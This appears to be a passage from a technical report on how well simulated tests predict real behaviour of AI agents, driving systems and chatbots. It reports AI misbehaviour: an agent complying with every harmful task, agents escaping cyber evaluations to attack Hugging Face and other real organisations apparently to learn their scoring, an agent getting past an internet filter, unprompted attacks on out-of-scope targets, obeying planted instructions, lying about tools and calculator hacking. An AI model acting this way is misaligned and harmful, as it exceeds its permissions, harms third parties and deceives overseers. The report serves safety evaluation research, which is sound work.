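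In one experiment, the auditor could also prepare the workplace before the conversation began. It wrote project instructions for the agent, filled the directory with supplier e-mails, expense reports and meeting notes, and created company databases and communication systems that the agent could use. A separate model wrote the files from a description of only the person's job, industry and daily tools, to keep hints of the crime out of them.

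The agent was Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running the model Claude Haiku 4.5. It ended up complying in every task, with or without the added workplace. A judge model then scored the runs from 0 to 100:

| Score | Without the added workplace | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm: how much the agent helped with the harmful task | 98.6 | 88.2 |
| Catastrophic risk: how large a harm its work could enable | 65.7 | 83.7 |
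| Combined harm and risk | 82.1 | 85.9 |
| Execution autonomy: how far it went beyond the request | 29.6 | 55.2 |

None of these is a probability. The combined score comes from the formula

(1 − r) × (h + c)/2,

where r is the share of tasks the agent refused, h is the harm score and c is the catastrophic risk score. Since r was zero in both conditions, the combined score is just the average of the other two. It rose by only 3.8 points because the harm score fell while the risk score climbed. For execution autonomy, the judge compared each run with a reference run fixed at 50. In that run, someone had asked for a secure way to transfer money, and the agent built a whole cryptocurrency payment system.

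Song and Qi suggest that the agent produced more complete work because its setting was realistic. That is plausible, but the setting also gave the agent more material and more systems to build on, which could raise the scores even if the agent found neither workplace convincing. Each condition had only 30 tasks, so the small rise in the combined score could easily be chance. The experiment compared two simulations, so it can't show which is closer to how the agent would behave in a real company. It does suggest that testing an agent in an empty directory may underestimate how much it does without being asked.

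### How well a language model plays a tool

All these tests assume that the simulated tools reply roughly as real ones would. Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, checked this by testing the simulator instead of the agent. They took 400 tool calls from 167 small software environments, such as a booking system or a fund manager's database. Seven language models received the state of the system before the call, the call and the tool's code, and had to predict the tool's reply and every change to the stored data. The researchers ran the actual code to get the right answers.

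Overall, the models got the resulting state entirely right in 32.5% to 42.3% of cases. The result depended heavily on whether the call was supposed to change anything:

| Changes the call should make | Resulting state entirely correct |
|---|---|
| None | 99–100% |
| 1 | 36–72% |
| 2 | 8–28% |
| 3 | 24–36% |
| 5 | 0–4% |
| 7 to 12 | 4–28% |

The rates recover a little at the bottom because some large updates are repetitive. For example, blocking ten consecutive calendar dates makes ten changes that all follow one pattern.

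This weakness is a problem for safety testing because testers worry about actions that change the state, often in several places, such as deleting a record or sending a payment. The models almost perfectly handled calls that change nothing, such as reading a list of files.

The models made several kinds of mistake. Some invented rules that the code didn't contain. One model rejected three wildlife sightings that the system should have accepted, calling them duplicates made within a minute of each other when they were more than eleven days apart. In another case, when the agent asked for an analysis of one company's shares, the simulator added a second company. The models also tended to leave out side effects, such as the log entry that a system writes when someone returns equipment.

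Many of these errors would be invisible to an agent, because the tool correctly reports that the operation succeeded but stores the wrong data. For four of the models, at least half of the wrong states in the harder cases came with exactly the right reply.

The strict scoring makes the figures look worse than they would be for some tests. About a quarter of the failures with three or more changes involved values such as the exact time of the call, which a model can't know without running the program. In one case a model found all five changes, but its whole answer was marked wrong because a timestamp was off by 34 seconds, an error that would affect few safety verdicts.

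The test was easier than the real job in that the models had the tool's code and the correct state before every call, and an error in one case didn't carry over to the next. A model that simulates a tool from a written description has to work out the current state from the conversation so far. If it handled each simple change correctly 72% of the time, the best rate in the table, and its errors were independent, the state would be entirely correct after four changes in about 27% of runs. Letting the models reason before answering barely helped, with overall scores of 39.0% to 43.5%.

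Liu and colleagues also trained a much smaller model specifically to simulate tools. It scored 45.3%, slightly higher than any of the seven large models without reasoning, but it too got almost every case with five changes wrong.

### How a contradictory reply spoils a verdict

One error in *EnvSimBench* shows how this can affect a safety test. The simulator received a call to mark a task as finished, along with data listing the task as still in progress. It replied that someone had already completed the task, and changed nothing.

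The same kind of error could occur in the backup test from the beginning of this report, where someone asks an agent to free disk space on a company's servers. A language model simulates the storage system, and a rule marks the agent as failing if no backup remains at the end.

| Step | What the agent does | What the simulated tool replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lists the backups | There are two, one on this server and one at another site |
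| 2 | Checks the copy at the other site | It is complete and passed its last check |
| 3 | Deletes the backup on this server | Deleted, and 400 GB are now free |
| 4 | Lists the backups again | There are no backups |

The rule fails the agent based on the last reply. But the agent checked for a second copy before deleting the first, and none of its actions could have removed that second copy. The verdict is a false alarm, because the simulator failed to keep track of the second copy. An engineer who sees only the verdict might train the agent to refuse a reasonable request.

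The opposite mistake can produce false confidence. Suppose step 1 shows only one backup, and the agent deletes it without checking anything. If the simulator fails to record the deletion and still lists the backup at step 4, the rule passes an agent that destroyed the company's only backup.

A grader who reads the whole record might notice either contradiction. The tester could then discard the run, but this biases the results. Simulators make most of their mistakes on calls that change something, so the discarded runs would tend to be those in which the agent deleted, sent or paid for something. The remaining runs would make the agent look more cautious than it is.

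It is better to keep the facts outside the language model. A short program can store the list of backups and update it after every deletion, so the model only has to turn the result into a natural reply. The verdict then comes from the stored list. *SynthTools* (2025) takes a smaller step in this direction by using code to check the form of each call before a language model writes the reply. It also uses another model to filter out tools that are likely to produce errors.

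### Invented replies compared with real software

The alternative is to run the real software on an isolated machine. OpenAgentSafety, one of the test suites that Li and colleagues review, does this for 356 tasks. Its agents use a real command line, browser and messaging program, each inside a *container*, a sealed-off part of a computer with its own files and programs. Agents can actually delete files in the container, and the tester can restore everything afterwards.

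| | Replies invented by a language model | A program that stores simulated data | Real software in isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work for a new tool | A written description | Code for each tool | Installation, accounts and invented data |
| Consistency | Replies may contradict each other | Good, as far as the code goes | That of the real software, including its faults |
| Range of tools | Almost anything someone can describe | Whatever someone has coded | Software that the tester can install or copy |
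| Example | ToolEmu | Jia and colleagues | OpenAgentSafety |

Li and colleagues estimate that an evaluation takes about 15 minutes with ToolEmu and about 8 hours with real sandboxes. Simulated replies also allow tests involving systems that testers would not be given access to, such as a hospital's patient records or the controls of a power station.

Of the 40 sets of agent safety tests in the review, 34 run in a sandbox (a closed test environment), four use containers and only one runs live. None has been compared with records of what went wrong after agents were deployed.

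Li and colleagues argue that less realistic environments make agents look safer. Agents in OpenAgentSafety behaved unsafely in 50% to 86% of the tasks that gave them an opportunity to do so, compared with 23.9% in ToolEmu. But the two suites used different tasks and agents, and the ToolEmu figure covers only its safest agent. A fair comparison would run the same agent through the same scenarios with simulated tool replies and with real software. RAS-Eval, another suite in the review, supports both simulated and real tools and could be a starting point.

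There may still be something to their explanation. An agent can seem safe because it isn't capable enough to finish a harmful task.

The range of tools matters because an agent's results on one kind of risk are a poor guide to its results on another. When Li and colleagues ran twelve models through four existing sets of tests, the four rankings of the models agreed no better than random rankings would. GPT-5.4, for example, had one of the best scores for refusing harmful tasks. Two of the other sets planted hidden instructions in the agent's data, and GPT-5.4 obeyed them in every case in one set and in none in the other. A tester with only one realistic sandbox will therefore miss many risks. Invented replies let the tester try many situations quickly, and the most worrying ones can then be rebuilt with real software.

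### Cyber ranges

Testers of hacking skills use a *cyber range*, a network of real or virtual computers built for practice attacks, with deliberate weaknesses for the attacker to find. The computers run real software because whether an attack works depends on the exact behaviour of many programs. A language model that made up the programs' replies could let an impossible attack succeed, even if the replies looked realistic.

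The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, has a cyber range that simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network. The agent must complete the steps in order, so testers can record how far it gets as well as whether it finishes. This is more informative than pass or fail alone, because an agent with a 95% chance of completing each step would complete all 32 in about 19% of attempts, and most of its failures would come after real progress.

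The range has to be reliable for the same reason. If one machine is broken or impossible to attack, every agent stops there, and the tester may conclude that none of them is dangerous. But a range without security staff watching for intruders is easier to attack than a well-defended company. Success there shows that an agent can link many steps together, but not that it could do so unnoticed.

### Tests that reached real organisations

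In 2026, several agents escaped tests like these and entered real computer systems. The largest case began on 11 July, when agents in a cyber evaluation at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI did not realize that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

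The evaluation was supposed to keep the agents isolated. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had authorised. Around 700 of them joined the attack, which targeted a real company even though the exercise was artificial. METR thought their main aim was to find out how the test scored them.

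Ten days after OpenAI's discovery, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Configuration errors had given the models access to real systems. The earliest case dated from April. In one case, a model published harmful software that ran on 15 systems.

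Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks. Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Despite these measures, on 20 September an agent in training at OpenAI got past a filter on its internet connection and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other tool use by its most capable models, including in evaluations, until it had better safeguards.

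### Realism against isolation

The connections that make a test realistic often also let an agent do damage. Real agents download software, search the web and log in to other companies' services. If a tester blocks all of this, the agent may fail because it can't install a program it would normally use, and the result will understate what it can do. The agent may also infer from the missing internet connection that it is in a test. If the tester leaves the connection open, safety depends on a filter that the agent may be good at getting past.

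An agent's beliefs about the test can make this worse. If the instructions describe the whole exercise as a simulation, an agent that accidentally reaches a real company may treat it as another practice target, even if it would never knowingly attack a real company.

Testers can reduce the conflict by storing the software packages the agent is likely to need on a server inside the range and replacing the live web with saved pages. They can also give the agent passwords that work only inside the test, which limits the damage if it does get out. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends similar limits for agents in ordinary use, including narrow permissions, restricted credentials and sandboxed tools. Jia and colleagues propose adding realism in stages. Testers would first make the simulated tools less reliable, then move selected scenarios to test versions of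 real applications, and only at the end let agents do limited real work, with a person approving any action that could have serious consequences.

Testers can also simulate the outside world that the agent is supposed to leave alone. The UK AI Security Institute did this with an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with its safeguards against hacking requests switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model attacked targets outside its assignment, unprompted, in 29.2% of runs. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3%. Because every target was simulated, the institute could count these attacks without putting a real company at risk. The method covers only the outside targets that someone thought to build, and presumably nobody had thought to simulate Hugging Face's systems.

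## The same test run in simulation and on physical machines

The most direct way to measure the reality gap is to run the same test in simulation and on a physical machine and compare the results. The paired trials described earlier were used this way to correct an estimated failure rate. Paired tests can also help a tester find which part of a simulator is wrong, but only if the tester can swap the parts one at a time. A simulator may have unrealistic pictures, steering and brakes at once, and the tester can't tell from a wrong verdict which of them caused it.

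### A small car in four settings

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) swapped the parts of a test in this way in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, using a Donkey Car, a small open-source vehicle popular for driving experiments. The car carries a camera and a depth sensor, which works like a lidar with a range of 5 metres. Its *digital twin*, a virtual copy of the car and its indoor track, runs in a game engine.

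The researchers tested two driving systems. The *end-to-end* system is a single neural network that turns each camera image into driving commands. It learned from 50 laps of real driving in one room. The *modular* system has separate parts that find obstacles in the depth data, plan a path around them and steer along it.

| Setting | What the driving system sees | What moves |
|---|---|---|
| Software-in-the-loop | Simulated sensor data | A simulated car |
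| Vehicle-in-the-loop | Simulated sensor data | The real car |
| Mixed reality | Real sensor data with virtual obstacles added | The real car |
| Real track | Real sensor data | The real car |

In the vehicle-in-the-loop setting, motion-capture cameras measure the real car's position about 100 times a second. The simulator moves the virtual car to the same place and renders what its sensors would register there. In mixed reality, the simulator renders only the obstacles and pastes them over the real camera image. For depth data, it compares the real and virtual distances at each pixel and keeps the shorter one, so a virtual box hides the wall behind it.

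Switching from software-in-the-loop to vehicle-in-the-loop changes how the car moves but not its sensor data. Switching from vehicle-in-the-loop to mixed reality changes only the sensor data. The researchers could therefore separate the *actuation gap*, the difference in how the car responds to commands, from the *perception gap*, the difference in what its sensors register. Together, these produce the *behaviour gap*, the difference in how the car drives.

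The test used three courses. The easy course had two obstacles on straight stretches, where the car could see them well in advance. The hard course had one obstacle on a bend and another just after it. The third course was in a different room, with a track, floor and background that the end-to-end system had never seen.

### Which failures carried over

A run counted as a failure if the car hit an obstacle or left its lane. The researchers repeated the real runs in the first room until at least four had succeeded, which is why the modular system has eight runs on the hard course.

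| Driving system and course | Real track | Software-in-the-loop | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, new room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
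| Modular, new room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 0 of 3 |

The full simulation made both kinds of error. On the hard course, it raised a false alarm about the end-to-end system, which drove the real course without trouble, and gave false confidence in the modular system, which failed half of its real runs. In the new room, it gave false confidence in the end-to-end system, which failed every time on the real track.

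Over all six rows, the real car failed in 7 of 29 runs and the simulated car in 5 of 29. The simulated car did not fail in any combination of system and course where the real car did, so comparing only the totals could mislead a tester into thinking the simulator was fairly accurate.

Mixed reality matched the real counts in every row. On the hard course, the modular system also hit obstacles at the same place as on the real track, although it left the lane at slightly different points. The vehicle-in-the-loop runs had 2 failures in 8, which is closer to the real count than none, but the system hit a different obstacle and left the lane somewhere else.

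### Why perception mattered more than movement

The simulated car moved differently from the real one. Given the same commands, its turning radius on left turns was 0.81 metres smaller than the real car's 1.79 metres. On right turns, the radius was only 0.16 metres too small, and the researchers suspect that the digital twin was calibrated on right turns. On sharp turns between set points, the simulated path strayed 0.38 metres from the real one.

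Their results for driving straight ahead are harder to interpret. They report that the simulated car travelled 30% too far in three-second trials but that its average speed was 70% too low. The two figures can't both be true of the same three seconds.

Putting the real car in the loop removed most of these differences, as expected, because the same car was now moving in both tests. Braking was an exception, as the car took 18 cm to stop in the physical test, 2 cm less in simulation, and 5 cm more with the vehicle in the loop.

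The sensor data differed much more. The researchers compared camera pictures using a structural similarity measure, where identical pictures score 1. Fully simulated pictures of obstacles scored 0.21 against the real ones, and mixed-reality pictures scored 0.93. The high mixed-reality score is unsurprising because most of the picture is real. The average error in the depth data fell by 64%, from about 11 cm to 4 cm.

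On the hard course, the end-to-end system's results changed with the pictures it received, not with whether the car's movement was real or simulated. It still failed all five runs when it drove the real car using simulated pictures, but it passed all five when it received real pictures with virtual obstacles.

Lambertenghi and colleagues also tested the modular system with its obstacle detector bypassed, giving the planner the true positions of the obstacles. The system then passed all eight runs on the real track and all eight in simulation. Its earlier failures on the real track had come from detecting obstacles too late, a problem that didn't appear in simulation because the simulator's depth data was clean. The simulated steering was still imperfect, but this didn't change whether the system passed. The average distance between the real and simulated paths also dropped from 1.37 to 0.25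 metres, probably in part because the real car no longer stopped halfway.

The researchers couldn't run this extra experiment on the end-to-end system because it has no separate detector to bypass. They attribute its failures in the new room to the unfamiliar surroundings. The simulator's unchanging graphics left out much of what was new about the room, so the system drove through the simulated version without difficulty.

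### Limits of the small car

Eight runs are too few to show that mixed reality accurately reproduces the modular system's failure rate, because four failures in eight runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 16% to 84%. If the true rates in simulation and on the track were equal, a split as uneven as 0 and 4 failures in eight runs each would occur by chance about 8% of the time. The end-to-end result on the hard course is stronger, because a split of 0 and 5 failures in five runs each would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

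The relative size of the perception and movement gaps could also be different for a full-size car. In the straight-line tests, the Donkey Car averaged about 0.6 metres per second, less than half of walking pace, on a flat indoor floor, so its weight and suspension hardly mattered. On a wet motorway, an error in the simulated tyres could easily change whether the simulated car stops in time. The researchers acknowledge that their simulator's plain graphics may also have exaggerated the perception gap. They expect similar problems with full-size cars and industrial simulators, but to a different degree.

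Other researchers have done little to test whether a small vehicle is a valid substitute for a full-size one. Only one of the 235 studies in the 2026 review by Lambertenghi and colleagues set out to check this.

### Disagreement between simulators

Testers without a physical car sometimes check their results in a second simulator, but two simulators can disagree even on very simple tests. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) tested a lane-keeping system on a 70-metre road with three bends in three widely used simulators. The car stayed in its lane in one simulator and left it in the other two.

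They then searched for failures of three lane-keeping systems. When the search used one simulator, on average only 47% of the failures it found also occurred in the others. They developed a method that tests the car on every road in two simulators at once and steers the search towards roads where it fails in both. This raised the share to 70%. Running a separate search in each simulator and merging the results gave 65%.

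An earlier experiment shows that few findings may carry over from one simulator to another. Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020), in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, moved a commercial pedestrian-warning system from one professional simulator to another. To make the comparison fair, they reduced the scene to a straight street with one pedestrian crossing from the right, and varied only the car's speed and the pedestrian's position, direction and speed. The only condition they found that made the system likely to miss the pedestrian in both simulators was a car speed above 72 km/h.

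In both of these experiments, the simulators were supposed to be interchangeable, whereas *SimFusion* deliberately paired a fast simulator with a more detailed one.

A failure that occurs in several simulators is a better candidate for investigation, because a bug in one of them is less likely to have caused it. A pass in several simulators is weaker evidence. The small car's modular system passed in simulation because the depth data was too clean, and a second simulator with equally clean data would also have passed it. The 2026 review similarly notes that researchers have found benefits from combining simulators, but that these don't establish agreement with physical results.

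### Different verdicts from the same simulator

A single simulator can also give different verdicts when testers repeat a scenario without changing anything. Programmers call such tests *flaky*. Osikowicz and colleagues found that a third of the driving scenarios they ran in CARLA were potentially flaky, according to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026). They traced this to unintended randomness in the simulator, from sources such as bugs and the software that draws the images. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) adds two more causes: the physics calculations, and programs that run at the same time and don't always finish in the same order.

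Other tests are more stable. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of its test cases were flaky, depending on the definition of a failed test. The researchers discarded those cases from their dataset. Discarding flaky cases may remove some of the most informative ones, because a scenario in which the car only just avoids a failure is especially likely to pass on one run and fail on another.

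Unstable verdicts limit how well even a perfect simulator can match reality. Suppose that a car fails a certain scenario in 30% of runs, both on the road and in the simulator. If a tester runs it once in each, the chance that the two verdicts agree is

0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.58.

The tester would see a disagreement 42% of the time, even with no reality gap. To avoid mistaking this for a simulator error, testers need to repeat the scenario in both settings and compare the failure rates.

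How testers combine the results of repeated runs also matters. One of the simulators that Borg and colleagues used failed to deliver about a fifth of its messages to the warning system, so they ran each scenario in it 20 times and kept the most frequent measurements. This rule works for random faults in the test equipment, but it can hide intermittent failures in the system under test, because a scenario that fails in 8 of 20 runs would count as a pass.

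### Ranking robots and predicting their success rates

Robot developers often want to know which of several versions of their software is best, and a simulator can rank them well even if the success rates it predicts are wrong. In the Veo experiment described earlier, the world model ranked versions of a robot's software well but underestimated how often they would succeed in real trials.

World Labs, a company that develops world models, describes a system that rebuilds a real task as a simulation. According to its *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026), tests in these simulations predict the relative performance of different robot software and the conditions in which it fails. This claim is about ranking, and it comes from the company that makes the product. In one demonstration, a two-armed robot packs a box using the same fixed sequence of movements in simulation and in reality, with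 closely matching results. This is a useful check of the simulated physics, but because the movements are fixed, it can't show whether the robot would choose the same ones from simulated pictures as from real ones. Simulated pictures misled the small car's end-to-end system.

A simulation can rank software versions correctly but get their failure rates wrong. In an invented example, four versions of a program control a robot that packs boxes. The simulated gripper has too much friction, so objects slip out of it less often than they would from the real one.

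| Version | Success in simulation | Success in reality |
|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 88% |
| B | 95% | 80% |
| C | 92% | 71% |
| D | 85% | 55% |

The versions rank in the same order in both columns, with a correlation of 0.998. A developer who uses the simulator to choose the best version will correctly pick A. But if the company requires a success rate of at least 90%, versions A, B and C all pass in simulation but fail in reality.

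The correlation doesn't show this because it stays the same if we add a constant to every simulated rate or multiply them all by the same positive number. Every system's simulated failure rate could be a tenth of its real one, and the correlation would still be perfect. To learn the real failure rate, a tester needs real trials to correct the simulated results, as in the paired method described earlier.

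A simulator can also rank two systems in the wrong order while its overall failure rate looks about right. This happened with the small car on the hard course. On the real track, the end-to-end system failed in 0 of 5 runs and the other system failed in 4 of 8. In the full simulation, the end-to-end system failed in all 5 runs and the other system failed in 0 of 8. Together, the two systems failed in 4 of 13 runs on the track and 5 of 13 in simulation.

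In one example, too much simulated friction helps every version of the packing software. In the other, unrealistic camera pictures harmed only the system that used a camera, and unrealistically clean depth data helped only the other system. A simulated ranking is therefore easier to trust when it compares versions of one system with the same sensors than when it compares systems built in different ways. Even then, a new version may depend on something earlier versions ignored, such as shadows in the picture, and the simulator may render it badly.

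### From realistic parts to matching verdicts

The small-car experiment is useful partly because it traces an error from the sensor data, through the car's behaviour, to the verdict. Few studies report enough detail to do this. The 2026 review by Lambertenghi and colleagues selected 235 studies from 4,195 search results. Of these, 76% tried to reduce the gap between simulation and reality, and 132 studies made some direct or matched comparison of the two.

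The reviewers also recorded what each study measured:

| What the study measured | Number of studies |
|---|---|
| Sensor data or perception, such as picture similarity or detected objects | 107 |
| Driving behaviour, such as speed or path | 96 |
| Vehicle movement, such as acceleration or steering | 37 |
| Safety outcomes, such as collisions | 34 |

Of the 61 studies that measured more than one of these, nine covered at least three, and three covered all four. Only eight studies reported how often the system passed or failed, or how often a human driver had to take over. The review doesn't report how many of the 61 checked whether an error in one measurement caused a difference in another, so the number that traced an error to a verdict may be even smaller.

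The review's central argument is that each of these links needs its own evidence. More realistic pictures may not change the car's behaviour if the driving system already detected everything it needed in the old ones. And a very small error can change the test result when the car only narrowly passes or fails. At 30 mph, a car travels about 1.3 metres in a tenth of a second. If the simulated car stops one metre short of a child but the real brakes respond a tenth of a second later, the real car hits the child, even if the simulated pictures are perfect.

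Using a real component doesn't guarantee a correct verdict either. The vehicle-in-the-loop runs used the real car, and its movement was nearly always accurate, but the end-to-end system failed five runs that it should have passed. Reporting only that the test included a physical vehicle, or that its path errors had fallen by over 90%, would have made the verdicts seem more reliable than they were.

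The reviewers therefore recommend that researchers publish matched runs with a full table of passes and failures. A single agreement rate can hide what matters most, as in this invented set of 100 matched runs:

| | Passes in reality | Fails in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Passes in simulation | 90 | 5 |
| Fails in simulation | 4 | 1 |

The verdicts agree in 91 of the 100 runs, but the simulator caught only one of the car's six real failures. A program that printed "pass" for every scenario, without simulating anything, would agree with reality in 94 runs. The reviewers also want separate results for routine scenarios and for those close to the limit, because many easy passes can raise the overall agreement rate.

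Other researchers usually can't work out such a table themselves. Of the 235 studies, 188 released no code, data or other test material, and only two released both code and data.

### Agreement in dangerous conditions

As with the paired trials described earlier, researchers run these matched tests where a failure does little harm. For dangerous conditions, they have to assume the simulator is about as accurate as it was in safe ones.

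The small car shows how this assumption can fail. On the easy course, both driving systems passed every run in all four settings, 40 runs in total. A tester who stopped there would have found perfect agreement between simulation and reality. For the hard course, the researchers only moved the obstacles, yet the full simulation gave the wrong result for both systems.

Mixed reality can extend matched trials to some dangerous conditions. A real taxi could brake for a virtual child, as in the vehicle-in-the-loop test described earlier, but with real light and camera noise as well. The test would still depend on whether the taxi's sensors register the virtual child as they would a real one. In the small-car experiment, a virtual obstacle 40 cm ahead scored 0.81 out of 1 for overlap with the real object it represented. For two obstacles side by side at 160 cm, the score fell to 0.29, probably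 because of distortion near the edges of the lens.

Testers can check a virtual child against a dummy on a track or recordings of children who crossed the street safely, but not against a real child who runs out too late for the taxi to stop. For that case, they have to rely on what they learned from the safer cases.

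## Simulated behaviour of language models compared with deployment

Once a chatbot is in use, its developer can count how often it misbehaves in hundreds of thousands of real conversations and compare the counts with a simulation. Carmakers can't check a simulated crash rate against thousands of real crashes in this way. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated and real misbehaviour for three of OpenAI's models.

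A team at OpenAI used a method they call deployment simulation to forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release. They took recent conversations between users and the model about to be replaced, cut each one off after one of the user's messages, and had the new model write the next reply. A grader model checked each reply for misbehaviour, and the share of bad replies became the forecast. After the release, the same grader checked real conversations with the new model.

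The scenarios in this study are a random sample of what people actually asked, so they follow the operating distribution of the old model. The study therefore does not test with AI-generated scenarios, but it is a useful yardstick for tests that do, because it shows how well a simulation can predict real failure rates when its scenarios come straight from use. A test with invented scenarios is subject to the same simulator errors, and its scenarios may also be unrealistic.

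The simulation covers only one reply, so it leaves out how the user would have reacted. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments, but this didn't meaningfully improve the forecasts.

### What the study measured

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after software had removed identifying details. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out business accounts, programming agents and conversations with attached files, so the results provide little evidence about those uses.

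The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

The same grader produced the forecast and the later count. If it misses half of all lies, it will do so in both, and the two numbers can agree even though the true rate is twice as high. The study therefore tests whether the simulation predicts the grader's verdicts on real conversations, not whether those verdicts are correct.

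The main forecasts were for GPT-5.4. The team registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic, filed new forecasts on 20 April and first looked at the real results the next day. They therefore made the final forecasts after the release but without having seen the real results. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective.

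### How good the forecasts were

When the real rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 84% of cases across all 20 behaviours. Some of these behaviours had no matching set of *challenging prompts*, an existing OpenAI test made up of real prompts that had caused misbehaviour before. Where the two methods could be compared, the simulation got the direction right in 92% of cases, against 54% for the challenging prompts.

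The 92% and 54% are 12 and 7 out of 13 cases. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were on extremism, where no model failed any prompt, so the test predicted no change. Nobody knows before a release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. Across all 27 comparable cases, including smaller changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16.

Predicting the actual rates was harder. Across the three releases, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in incidents per 100,000 replies. The first column of numbers is the rate for GPT-5.2, the previous model in the study, which is also the forecast of no change.

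| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools about three times as often as GPT-5.2. But it did not beat the no-change forecast overall. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how surprising it made the real count:

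score = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N,

where p is the forecast rate, N is the number of real replies and K is the number that showed the behaviour. Lower scores are better. The simulation scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average was slightly worse. It won 8 of the 11 cases in which the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and only 3 of the 9 in which it stayed closer to the old rate.

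This score gives the most weight to common behaviours, and excluding just one behaviour, inventing facts, would have put the simulation ahead. The average is therefore weak evidence against the method, but it doesn't support choosing the simulation over last year's numbers when little has changed. The forecasts made before the release didn't beat the no-change forecast either.

The simulation estimated rates more accurately than the challenging prompts for 6 of 9 behaviours. Its average score was also better (p = 0.047), but the researchers don't count this as a confirmed finding because they corrected an error in the challenging-prompt estimates after seeing the results. Challenging prompts can give misleading estimates. For example, GPT-5.4 passed all the challenging prompts for help with non-violent crime, which led to a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000. The simulation predicted 12.0, and the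 real rate was 11.4.

The largest forecasting error was on *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The real rate was about 21 times the forecast. The behaviour had become three times as common, but a developer relying on the forecast would have thought it had nearly disappeared.

Calculator hacking is also the study's best evidence that a simulation can reveal new problems. The behaviour first appeared with GPT-5.1, and an automated audit of simulated GPT-5.1 replies would have found it before release. But the researchers ran this audit in hindsight, and calculator hacking is a single, fairly common behaviour. For GPT-5.4, they found no new kind of misbehaviour in about 700,000 real conversations. If their audit detects any behaviour that occurs at least ten times, this result rules out new behaviours that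 occur in more than about 3 per 100,000 conversations.

### Errors from the environment and from the conversations

A forecast can be wrong because people talk to the new model about different things, or because the simulated environment differs from the one real users have. To separate the two, the team ran GPT-5.4 in the simulator again, this time on openings from its own release. The ratio between forecast and reality then splits into two factors:

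forecast / real = (rate on old openings / rate on new openings) × (rate on new openings / real).

Both rates in the first factor come from the simulator, so only the openings differ. In the second factor, the model and the period of use are the same, so the difference is mostly in the environment.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The openings can therefore account for at most a factor of about 2.5 in the 21-fold error on calculator hacking, and the environment accounts for the remaining factor of eight or more.

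Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the simulated replies with different software from the system that serves ChatGPT users, a problem they say they have since fixed. Calculator hacking may have been especially sensitive to this difference because it involves misusing a tool, so a small change in how the model receives or calls the browser could make it much rarer. Openings probably changed less because people asked for similar things a few months later.

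The two errors can also cancel each other out, so a good forecast doesn't prove that the simulator is accurate.

Developers can look for some environment errors before a release by also simulating the old model and comparing its simulated and real rates. GPT-5.2's simulated harassment rate was 37.6 per 100,000, while its real rate was 56.0. Scaling the GPT-5.4 forecast by the same ratio would have raised it from 36.5 to about 54, much closer to the real rate of 63.4. This correction is similar to the one with paired trials described earlier, and it works only if the simulator is wrong by about the same factor for both models.

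Misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although OpenAI also changed the models' instructions during that time. The team had sampled the openings from a long period of past use and now thinks that using only the most recent conversations might have been better.

### Simulating the tools of a programming agent

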